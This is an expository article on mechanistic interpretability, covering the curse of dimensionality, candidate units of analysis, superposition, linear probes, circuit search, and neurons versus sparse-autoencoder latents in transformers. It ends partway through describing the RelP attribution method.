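# The curse of dimensionality and the choice of unit of analysis in very large neural networks

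## Why a large network must be divided into parts

A *unit of analysis* is the kind of part into which a researcher divides a neural network in order to study each part separately. A trained network is a very long list of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusted until the outputs were good. Nobody chose those numbers to be easy to interpret, and the network has no labelled parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, therefore have to decide what the parts are before they can describe them. They have proposed single neurons, directions in the space of a layer's values, entries in a learned dictionary, whole subgraphs and pieces of the weights, but they have not agreed on which to use.

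A large network must be divided into parts because so many quantities in it can vary at once, a difficulty mathematicians call the curse of dimensionality.

### What a transformer contains

Transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are the main subject of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A transformer language model takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next *token*. Tokens are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and a fixed list of them makes up the model's vocabulary. The model looks up each incoming token in a table and replaces it with a vector, which is a row of numbers. That vector is the start of the *residual stream*, a vector at each token's position that every later stage reads from and adds to.

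The stages come in layers, and each layer does two things. First its *attention heads* move information between positions. A head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at earlier ones, gives each a share of its attention, and adds a mixture of what it finds there to the current vector. Then a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number that results, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the width of the stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, one can write the layer as

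$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h'), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(h') = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1) + b_2$$

where $h$ is the residual stream and $\sigma$ the nonlinear function. In the original transformer $\sigma$ turned negative numbers into zero and left the others alone. A *neuron* is one coordinate of $\sigma(W_1 h' + b_1)$, so each MLP has as many neurons as $W_1$ has rows. Since every stage only adds, the stream at any depth equals the token's first vector plus the sum of everything that earlier stages contributed.

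The entries of the matrices are the *weights*, or parameters. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes with the weights, such as neuron values and residual vectors, and they change with every input.

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is often studied because it runs on an ordinary computer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much larger. It is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters, and DeepSeek-AI's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives its dimensions.

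| | GPT-2 small | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50,257 | about 128,000 |
| Longest input, in tokens | 1,024 | 1 million |
| Layers | 12 | 61 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 4 × 7,168 |
| Attention heads, all layers | 144 | 7,808 |
| Neurons, all layers | 36,864 | about 72 million |
| Weights | 124 million | 1.6 trillion |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 72 million MLP neurons because it is a *mixture of experts*, in which each layer has 385 small MLPs of 3,072 neurons each. One of them processes every token, and a routing step picks six of the other 384 for each token. Processing any one token therefore uses about 1.3 million neurons. Moonshot's larger *Kimi K3*, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, but its attention layers have the same width of 7,168. Much of the growth went into more layers (93) and more experts per layer (896).

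### Too many inputs to check

We can't learn what a large network does just by running it and observing the results, because the number of cases to check grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this problem the "curse of dimensionality" in the 1950s.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, roughly the size of GPT-2's, allows 50,000 inputs of one token, 2.5 billion of two, and $50{,}000^{10}$, or about $10^{47}$, of ten, the length of a short sentence. A computer that ran a billion billion ten-token inputs every second would need about 200 billion times the present age of the universe to run them all. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the number of possible inputs of the maximum length has about five million digits.

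Some kinds of test avoid the curse of dimensionality, because a random sample estimates an average well however large the space is. A thousand randomly chosen prompts will give a model's error rate on some kind of question to within about three percentage points. But a failure that occurs on one prompt in a million will probably not appear in that sample. Barez and colleagues observe that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Correct answers on a finite test set also do not show which internal process produced them.

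### Reading the weights as a program

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, based an argument about method on the curse of dimensionality in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal essay of June 2022. He began with the familiar puzzle of how a network can learn a function over a vast input space from limited data. He wrote that anyone who wants to understand the trained function faces the same puzzle, with limited time instead of limited data, and that every approach to interpretability must somehow get around it.

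Researchers can fully understand a toy network whose inputs have so few dimensions that a person can survey the whole input space. They can also study how small changes to a single input would alter a network's output. Saliency maps do this for images by marking the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. The result holds only near that image, and it does not show how the network processes the marked pixels.

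Olah preferred to study a network the way a programmer studies a compiled program, a file of machine instructions stripped of names and comments. The program may accept astronomically many inputs, but the programmer never lists them, because the code is a finite description of what happens to all of them. That description does not grow exponentially with the size of the input. A network's weights are also a finite description. GPT-2 small accepts any of $50{,}257^{1024}$ full-length inputs, and its architecture and 124 million weights determine what it does with each one. The weights correspond to the program file, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or a direction to a variable.

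A network has a finite number of weights, but reading them all can still take a very long time. At one weight a second, GPT-2 small would take four years and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about fifty thousand. Olah answered the objection about size by saying that operating systems are also huge, yet people often manage to understand them eventually. He warned against expecting the work to be easy or the explanations short.

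A worse problem is that a weight has no meaning on its own. It fixes how strongly one activation affects a later one, so its meaning depends on theirs, just as `y = x + 5` is useless to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Whoever reads the weights must therefore understand the activations, which are also high-dimensional and so subject to the same curse. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream at one position holds 768 numbers. Sorting each number only into "high" or "low" would give $2^{768}$ combinations, or about $10^{231}$.

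The memory of a running computer is an enormous string of bits. A reverse engineer makes sense of it by working out which stretches of bits form a single variable, such as a loop counter or an account balance, and what each variable represents. Olah concluded that a network's activations must likewise be divided into pieces that a person can understand independently. He made an exception for special cases such as attention-only transformers, which lack the MLPs found in the models in general use. Their operations are linear enough that one can describe everything in terms of input tokens and output predictions, without interpreting the variables in between.

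Studying a network only on realistic inputs probably still leaves too many cases to cover. Nearly all of those $10^{47}$ strings are gibberish, and real sentences and photographs fill only a small region of the input space, the *data manifold*. Olah, who was once invested in studying networks only on this region, granted that it has fewer dimensions than the whole space but denied that it has few. For example, an object could be entering any natural photograph from any side, and each such object gives the picture another way to vary while staying realistic. This example is not a measurement, but simple arithmetic also suggests that there are very many realistic texts. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, a passage of a hundred tokens would have $10^{100}$ sensible versions. Studying only realistic inputs would also miss some of the prompts that people use to attack deployed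 models.

The analogy with programs is weaker on how information is stored. Programmers and hardware both favour memory in which most bytes hold one thing, but training does not guarantee a similar arrangement in a network. Olah thought that the nonlinear function often pushes a network towards using one neuron for one property, but he conceded that many neurons do not fit this pattern. His argument therefore establishes that if anyone is to explain a large network by reading its weights, the activations must divide into separately understandable variables. Only experiments on trained networks can determine whether they do.

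Some people expect large modules with separate jobs to matter more than variables. Olah agreed that modules would help. But he replied that a program written as one giant function is merely hard to follow, while the prospect of a program whose memory has no coherent variables is "terrifying".

Researchers cannot rely on guessing a network's variables from the way a person does the task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add and carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised only in retrospect. Sharkey and colleagues therefore make decomposition the first step of reverse engineering. The researcher then proposes what each part does and tests the proposal. If the test fails,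 the researcher must change either the description or the division. Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a human concept such as refusal and looking for the part of the network that corresponds to it, but they still need a view of what kind of thing a part may be.

### The candidate units

The architecture already divides a network into layers, attention heads and neurons, but none of these has turned out to be an obvious natural unit. Interventions on whole layers suggest that a layer is too coarse, and some representations appear to spread over several layers. Heads and neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues define a polysemantic neuron more strictly than everyday usage does. Inputs for each of two distinct concepts must make the neuron's value large, and changing that value must affect the model's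 behaviour with respect to both concepts.

Researchers have to construct the other candidate units. A *direction* assigns a fixed number to each coordinate of an activation. Multiplying each coordinate by its number and adding the results measures how far the activation points in that direction. A neuron is the special case in which all but one of the numbers are zero. Several directions together span a *subspace*, which can hold a property that takes more than one number to describe. A *sparse dictionary* is a long list of directions, learned by a small auxiliary network, that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from the list. Researchers who use one usually assume superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more properties than it has dimensions. A *circuit* is a subgraph of units and connections in the network's computation that carries out a given behaviour.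 *Parameter components* are pieces that add up to the network's original weights. They appeal to researchers partly because dictionaries, according to Sharkey and colleagues, split a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not the mechanism itself.

To find out whether a part matters, researchers often *ablate* it, replacing its value with zero or with its average over many inputs, and see what changes in the output. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and setting one neuron to zero makes the probability of "Paris" fall sharply, then that neuron contributed to the answer, but this does not make it the "Paris neuron". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that ablating a circuit measures the effect of one chosen intervention on the prompts tested, and does not show that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

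The term *feature* causes the most confusion. Joshi and colleagues find that it is used for a neuron, a direction, a dictionary entry and a node in a circuit, and they attribute this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. They call any subspace a feature and treat whether it means anything as a separate question. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the presence of a concept and causally influences its expression.

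Olah tried several definitions of a feature. One was a property of the input that people can put into words and that the network encodes as a direction, such as the presence of a car, but this excludes properties for which people have no words. Another was any of the independent units that a representation decomposes into, which he found vaguer but more satisfactory. A third was anything a network would ideally give its own neuron if it had enough neurons. He was dissatisfied with defining a feature as any function of the input, because a detector of cars and cats would then count as a feature just as much as a detector of cars.

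An arbitrary mixture of cars and cats can count as a feature under the subspace definition, but Olah's definitions are meant to exclude it. Two papers that count a model's features may therefore be counting different objects. It is safer to use *feature* for a property of the input that the network represents, whatever unit carries it, and *latent* for a dictionary entry. Many researchers already do so, as Sharkey and colleagues note, because "feature" has come to stand for several different ideas. Whether a given latent corresponds to any feature then has to be tested.

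## Why high dimension makes the parts hard to find

High dimension makes a network's variables hard to find. If each coordinate of an activation held one feature, a researcher could find them by working out what each of the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream tracks. But the coordinates may be arbitrary, and the space has room for many more features than coordinates. Almost any property seems readable from the activations if the dataset is small, and units can combine in more ways than anyone could test.

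### The coordinates may be arbitrary

The numbers in a vector depend on the axes used to describe it. An activation of (3, 4) becomes (5, 0) if one turns the axes so that the first axis points along the vector. Its length and its angles to other vectors stay the same. One can turn the axes of a transformer's residual stream this way throughout the model without changing any output.

Let $Q$ be a rotation matrix, so that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity. Replace every residual vector $h$ with $Qh$, multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$, and multiply every matrix that reads from it by $Q^\top$. The input to an MLP's neurons is then

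$$W_1 Q^\top (Q h) + b_1 = W_1 h + b_1$$

The neurons receive exactly what they received before, and their output returns to the stream in the new coordinates. All the layers share one stream, so they must all use the same $Q$, as must the token table and the final output matrix. Transformers also rescale the residual vector before each block reads it. RMSNorm, one version of this step, divides the vector by a multiple of its length, which rotation does not change. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that a model with RMSNorm computes the same outputs after any such rotation, and showed how to convert models that use the older LayerNorm. Its method uses this result to rotate a model until some coordinates carry little of the signal, then deletes those coordinates. This removed up to a quarter of Llama 2 70B's weights while preserving 99% of its performance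 on a set of standard tasks.

Choosing a rotation in $d$ dimensions means setting $d(d-1)/2$ independent numbers. The first axis can point along any unit vector, which takes $d-1$ numbers to specify. The second must also be perpendicular to the first, so it takes $d-2$, and so on down to zero for the last. The total is about 295,000 for GPT-2 small and about 75 million for GPT-3, whose width is $d = 12{,}288$. The GPT-3 total is more than half the number of weights in GPT-2 small.

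Attention heads add some freedom, because a head compares its "query" and "key" vectors only with each other, so one can transform the two in opposite ways without changing the result. Van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counted 1,473,409 redundant parameters in GPT-2 small from both sources, a little over 1% of its weights. Many recent models have less freedom inside the head because they use rotary position encoding, which rotates pairs of a head's coordinates by angles that depend on the token's position. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026), this leaves only a rotation and a rescaling within each pair. For queries and keys of 128 numbers, that cuts the free parameters from 16,384 to 128.

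Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested the invariance by randomly rotating a trained model of 200 million weights. Its loss changed by less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. Yet the original coordinates did not look arbitrary. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values, whereas a feature stored in a random direction would be spread thinly over all of them. Removing the parts of LayerNorm that depend on the coordinates did not get rid of these outliers. The researchers came to suspect Adam, the usual training algorithm, because it scales the update to each weight separately, so its updates depend on the axes in which the weights are stored. A later LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this suspicion with a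 small language model that was trained with plain gradient descent and had no privileged basis in its residual stream. The outliers therefore look like a by-product of training and don't show that individual coordinates of the stream have meanings.

A feature that lies along $v$ in the original model lies along $Qv$ in the rotated one, and measuring it gives the same number. But the researcher loses any hint about where to look. The same problem may arise between models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that transformers of one architecture, trained from different random starts, compute the same function up to a rotation of the stream. The evidence comes from models of at most 70 million weights, and rotating one model's activations to match another's did not make their weights match. If the hypothesis holds more widely, the coordinates of a direction found in one model will usually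 be meaningless in another.

### Many more directions than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, which makes superposition possible.

The *cosine* of the angle between two unit vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It also measures how much of one vector shows up when someone reads along the other. Fix one unit vector and choose another at random. One can turn the axes so that the fixed vector is the first axis, and the cosine is then just the first coordinate of the random vector. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$, and the cosine has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Large cosines are very rare. A standard bound for points on a sphere is

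$$P(|\cos| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

Now choose $N$ vectors at random. They form $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, and the chance that at least one pair exceeds $\varepsilon$ is no greater than the sum of the chances for each pair (the *union bound*). That sum is at most $N(N-1)\,e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. As long as it is below 1, some choice of $N$ vectors must keep every cosine within $\varepsilon$. Solving for $N$ gives roughly

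$$N \approx e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

| Dimensions | Typical cosine of two random vectors | Vectors guaranteed with all cosines below 0.1 | Vectors guaranteed with all cosines below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 0.036 | 7 | 2,200 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 28,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 12,288 | 0.009 | 2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁵³ |

The figure of 7 is correct but useless, since 768 dimensions can hold 768 vectors with pairwise cosines of exactly zero. The bound only guarantees what random choice can achieve. At this width, a limit of 0.1 is less than three times the typical cosine, so a random collection soon contains a pair that exceeds the limit. The formula grows exponentially with dimension, but for a limit of 0.1 it exceeds the trivial answer of $d$ vectors only above about 3,200 dimensions.

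### Superposition and its cost

That the room exists does not prove that networks use it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to find out. Its input $x$ lists the values of $n$ features. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the *sparsity*, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network must squeeze the list into $m$ numbers, fewer than $n$, and then restore it:

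$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, weighting each feature by its importance $I_i$.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on sparsity. When every feature was always active, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

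Suppose a network stores two features in one number, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and reads them back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only $x_1$ is active, with value 0.7, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, as they should be. If $x_2$ is also active, with value 0.5, the outputs are 0.2 and 0, and both are wrong. The network could instead use the number for $x_1$ alone and always guess the average for $x_2$. If the two features are equally important and each is active with probability $p = 1 - S$, the expected squared error is $p^2/3$ for sharing and $p/3 - p^2/4$ for dropping one feature, so sharing has the lower error whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.1$ its error is about nine times smaller, because both features are active on only one input in a hundred. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this problem with varying sparsity and importance, and found sharp boundaries between ignoring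 the second feature, sharing the dimension and giving the dimension to the second feature alone.

The nonlinear function is essential to this. Without ReLU, the network's loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network stores more features. The second is the *interference*, the error that each feature causes in the readings of the others, and because of it, storing more than $m$ features is never worthwhile. ReLU removes negative interference, at least when only one feature is active, and a slightly negative bias $b$ removes some of the small positive interference. In a regular pentagon, a feature of strength 1 adds 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours and −0.81 to the readings of the two features on the far side. ReLU removes the −0.81, and the bias reduces the 0.31.

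Interference grows with the number of active features. If $k$ features of strength 1 are active in random directions, the noise in the reading of any other feature is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With a hundred active features, the noise is 0.36 at 768 dimensions, which is a serious error, and 0.09 at 12,288. The exponential counts in the table therefore overstate how many features a network can use. Elhage and colleagues put an upper limit on superposition in their model using results from *compressed sensing*, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from a few measurements. If each feature is active with a fixed probability $p$, adding features also adds active features, and the number of dimensions required is at least proportional to $n\,p\log(1/p)$, where $n$ is the number of features. For a given $p$, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions,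 but the limit rises quickly as features become rarer. Reducing $p$ from 1% to 0.1% raises it nearly sevenfold.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic experiments, so there is little doubt about the toy model. It is less certain that large networks behave the same way. The experimenters chose a set of independent sparse features and trained the network to reconstruct them all, whereas a language model learns to predict the next token and nobody knows its features in advance. Elhage and colleagues cited observations from real networks that fit, such as the image classifier InceptionV1 having more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where one would expect features to be more specific and so rarer. They thought superposition itself would probably carry over to real models but were much less sure that the pentagons would.

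Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found something similar in small networks trained to evaluate logical formulas. Several neurons together computed each feature, and this set of neurons was the feature's code. Different features' codes shared neurons. The researchers could read the codes directly from the signs of the weights. When the formulas became too large for a network to fit enough codes, it could no longer evaluate them accurately.

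If a large network with $d$ dimensions stores more than $d$ features, no rotation of the axes can give each feature its own coordinate. The researcher must look for more than $d$ directions without knowing how many there are. Some directions must also be polysemantic, as Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up neighbouring features. This interference also affects the weights, which Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard as a central obstacle to describing how a model works in general rather than on one chosen prompt.

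### Almost any labelling looks readable

Given these difficulties, a researcher might prefer to start with a known property and look for it. The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on a network's activations to find a direction along which, for example, sentences about France give positive readings and all others negative. In high dimension, however, a probe can find such a direction even when the labels are meaningless, so its success doesn't by itself show that the network represents the property along that direction.

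Thomas Cover's theorem of 1965 says how often. Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions in *general position*, which means that no $d$ of them lie in a flat subspace of lower dimension through the origin. Each point can carry either of two labels, so there are $2^N$ labellings. Let $C(N,d)$ be the number that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. When a new point arrives, every separable labelling of the old points still works with at least one label for the new one. It works with both exactly when some separating boundary passes through the new point, and requiring that uses up one dimension. Hence

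$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1), \qquad C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The formula gives $2^d$ for $N = d$, which is every labelling, and exactly half of all labellings for $N = 2d$. The fraction falls abruptly around $N = 2d$. With 768 dimensions, a probe can fit more than 99.9% of all labellings of 1,400 points but only about three in 100,000 labellings of 1,700.

A researcher who labels 768 sentences by tossing a coin and trains a probe on GPT-2 small's residual stream can expect a perfect fit. A wider model makes this easier. At 12,288 dimensions, a perfect fit to ten thousand labelled examples is no evidence that the model represents the property being labelled.

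Testing the probe on sentences outside its training set exposes this failure, because coin tosses on old sentences do not predict coin tosses on new ones. But a high score on new sentences can also mislead. If a probe identifies nouns in new text with 95% accuracy, it may have memorised which words are usually nouns, since most of the words also occurred in the training text. To check, the researcher can run a *control task* by giving each word in the vocabulary one fixed random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. The network's training did not involve these labels, so any success comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise. A score of 90% on the control task would make the 95% for nouns unimpressive, while a score of 55% would mean that the activations probably carry information about nouns beyond the identity of the word. Even then, later layers may never use the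 direction that the probe found.

### Units act in combination

A researcher who has chosen a unit of analysis still has to find out which units produce a behaviour. Each of $n$ units can be in or out of the explanation, which gives $2^n$ possible subsets. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they have $2^{144}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, possible subsets. For its 36,864 neurons, the number of subsets has more than eleven thousand digits.

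Limiting the size of the subset helps only if the limit is very small. A computer can test all 10,296 pairs of heads and all 487,344 triples, but there are nearly $8 \times 10^{14}$ sets of ten, which would take about 24 years to test at a million a second. Including connections makes the search much larger, because GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, each a possible connection, and these pairs have about $10^{2861}$ subsets.

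Ablating the heads one at a time takes 144 tests, which would be enough if their effects added up, but they may not. Suppose either of two heads can copy a name into the answer, and one copy is enough. Ablating either head alone changes nothing, so both look irrelevant, but ablating both destroys the answer. If the answer instead needs both heads, ablating either one destroys it, so the two separate effects add up to twice the effect of ablating both.

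A step-by-step search works better. It removes heads one at a time and restores a head only if the behaviour is lost without it. Of the two copying heads in the example, it discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other, so two researchers who test them in opposite orders will report different circuits. A more sophisticated search can avoid this order dependence, but complexity theorists have shown that several general versions of the circuit-finding problem are intractable in the worst case.

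### What narrows the search

These counts assume no structure in the network, but trained networks have some. The sparsity that allows superposition also helps to undo it. Suppose a network has a million possible features but only 50 are active at a time. To recover all million values, compressed sensing requires a number of measurements proportional to $50\log(1{,}000{,}000/50)$, or about 500 multiplied by an unknown constant. This assumes that the researcher knows the features' directions and can use a more powerful method than a single network layer.

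Sparsity can also help researchers find the directions. Along the direction of a sparse feature, most activations are near zero and a few are large. If activations were instead normally distributed with equal spread in all directions, no statistic could single out one direction. Sparse autoencoders are built on the idea of searching for directions with the sparse pattern.

Features in real data also tend to occur together, which affects how a network stores them. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network with ten dimensions on two groups of ten features, with the features in each group always active together. The network made the directions within each group nearly perpendicular, so most of the interference was between features from different groups. If language models do the same, ordinary methods that assume perpendicular directions may work on a narrow set of prompts, such as questions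 about chemistry. Elhage and colleagues warned that this would not be enough for claims about a model's safety, which have to hold for every kind of input.

The network's nonlinear functions help by filtering interference, so a researcher can ignore overlaps too weak to affect the next layer. Black and colleagues give the example of two polysemantic neurons that both respond to car wheels but otherwise respond to different things. When both are active, their sum can push a car neuron in the next layer over its threshold, while their other meanings stay below the thresholds of the neurons that would detect them. The drawback is that meaning then depends on the strength of the activations as well as their direction. When Black and colleagues scaled up an image classifier's activations for a photograph of a cougar without changing their direction, the classifier's answer changed to cheetah.

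Nonlinear functions also limit the freedom to rotate. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so reordering or rescaling an MLP's neurons can preserve what the network computes, but a general rotation of their values would change it. This makes the neurons a privileged basis, and features are somewhat more likely to line up with them. Elhage and colleagues tested the strength of this tendency by training a network with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Each neuron represented a single feature when the features were always active, but every neuron was highly polysemantic when each feature was active one time in a thousand.

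## The case for neurons

The network already computes with neurons, so a researcher who takes them as the unit of analysis can find them just by running the model and recording their values. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the usual kind of sparse dictionary, has to be trained first, often separately for each layer, and its output only approximates the original activation. The difference is the *reconstruction error*, a part of the model's computation that no latent accounts for. Neuron values leave no such error because they are the activation.

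In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) say a main reason to prefer neurons is that using them introduces no error. They add that neurons make it easier to follow a model through training, since applying a dictionary at every stage takes extra computation. They think it is prudent to exhaust the possibilities of neurons first, because researchers don't yet know enough about what the true features are like.

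Rotating the neuron values would give new coordinates with the same advantages, since they would also take no work to find and leave no error. Anyone who favours neurons therefore needs a reason to prefer the original coordinates, and the nonlinear function provides one.

### Why rotation breaks a layer of neurons

If the inputs to a layer of two ReLU neurons are (1, −1), the outputs are (1, 0). The result changes if we rotate the inputs 45 degrees counterclockwise before applying ReLU and rotate them back afterwards. The rotated input is (√2, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, so rotating it back gives (1, −1) and keeps the −1 that the original layer removed. For the input (−1, 1), the original layer gives (0, 1), but the rotated input is (−√2, 0), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating that back still gives (0, 0).

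Without ReLU, the two rotations would cancel, as they do in the residual stream. ReLU still allows reordering and rescaling, but most recent language models use smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) restates a classical lemma that reorderings are the only linear changes of coordinates that one can make before GELU or SiLU and undo afterwards.

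A *privileged basis* is a set of coordinates that the architecture treats differently from any rotated set. It makes training more likely to align features with neurons, because the nonlinear function can cut off one neuron's value without changing the others. If a feature has its own neuron, the network can filter out weak interference with that feature without affecting other features. But when there are more features than neurons, superposition works against this alignment. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, but not a guarantee that it is.

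### Success in vision models, trouble in language models

The first large effort to explain a network neuron by neuron was on InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. That is few enough, according to the online journal Distill, for a group of people to attempt them all. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours on this work and concluded in *Zoom In* that a typical neuron, or in some cases another direction in activation space, is understandable.

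Their best example was a family of curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation. The photographs that activated these neurons most strongly contained such curves, and so did images that a computer optimised to activate them. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph, one detector's response faded and the detector for the next orientation took over. The incoming weights also formed a readable algorithm, which detected each curve by combining simpler line and curve detectors from earlier layers. The researchers then wrote weights by hand to follow this algorithm, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This evidence is unusually thorough, but it does not rule out that some rare images activate the same neurons for another reason.

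Other neurons in InceptionV1 were polysemantic. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers used optimised images to check that it was not detecting something the three have in common, and the images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately. Such neurons make weights hard to read. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues hoped that someone would either "unfold" a network so that each meaning got its own unit, or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

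The problem was worse in language models, where Elhage and colleagues found that neurons rarely seemed to correspond to clean features. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 described each of the 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, meaning that by GPT-4's estimate they accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* then tested the most confident of these descriptions and found that they had high error rates and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concepts named. Poor descriptions may partly explain these results, since people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. Still, most researchers gave up on single neurons and pursued the first of the two hopes, using sparse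 dictionaries.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues argue that neurons did worse in this comparison partly because researchers had tested them badly. They compared neurons with SAE latents on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 32 layers and 458,752 neurons. The model had to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb in sentences built from four templates. For each template, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

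| What the model must handle | Sentence and correct verb | Paired sentence and correct verb |
|---|---|---|
| Subject next to the verb | The parents → are | The parent → is |
| Subject inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers → like | The athlete that the manager → likes |
| Relative clause in between | The athlete that the managers like → does | The athletes that the managers like → do |
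| Prepositional phrase in between | The secretaries near the cars → have | The secretary near the cars → has |

A model gives each possible next token a score, its *logit*, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Arora and colleagues measured how far the logit of the right verb form exceeded that of the wrong one. They ranked all the units by estimated importance, kept the top $k$ as the circuit $C$, and set every other unit to its average value. If $m$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the whole model and $\varnothing$ the model with every unit ablated, then

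$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the right verb outscores the wrong one by 4 in the whole model, by 0 in the fully ablated model and by 3.8 in the circuit. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.95. The researchers also ablated the circuit and kept the rest. If the circuit is complete, the rest should score both verbs equally, so the same fraction should be close to zero.

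Their first change was to the "neuron" baseline. Earlier comparisons had used the 4,096 outputs of an MLP's second matrix, the *down-projection*. Arora and colleagues used the 14,336 inputs to that matrix, which are the actual neurons, and got circuits about 100 times smaller.

They attribute the gap to the privileged basis, and the algebra makes this plausible. The output of the MLP is

$$W_2\,a = \sum_i a_i\, w_i$$

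where $a_i$ is the value of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a column of 4,096 numbers. If only one neuron matters, a circuit of neurons needs one unit. A circuit of output coordinates needs nearly all the coordinates in which $w_i$ is large, and there is no reason for those to be few. Consistent with this, importance was spread more unevenly over neurons than over output coordinates, so the top few neurons accounted for more of the effect.

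Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents did. The second change was to how units were ranked. Ablating every unit separately would take too long, so researchers estimate importance from gradients, which measure how much the answer would change if a unit's value changed slightly. The usual method, *integrated gradients*, moves the value in small steps from its level on the paired sentence to its level on the original, and averages the gradient along the way. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which required ten backward passes through the model. The resulting estimates are often noisy in deep networks.

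Their alternative, RelP, needs one backward pass. It fixes the attention shares, the number that rescales the residual vector, and part of the nonlinear function at their values on the sentence in question. The remaining computation is simple enough for one gradient to describe. A unit's score is the difference $v - v'$ between its values on the two sentences, multiplied by the gradient of $m$.

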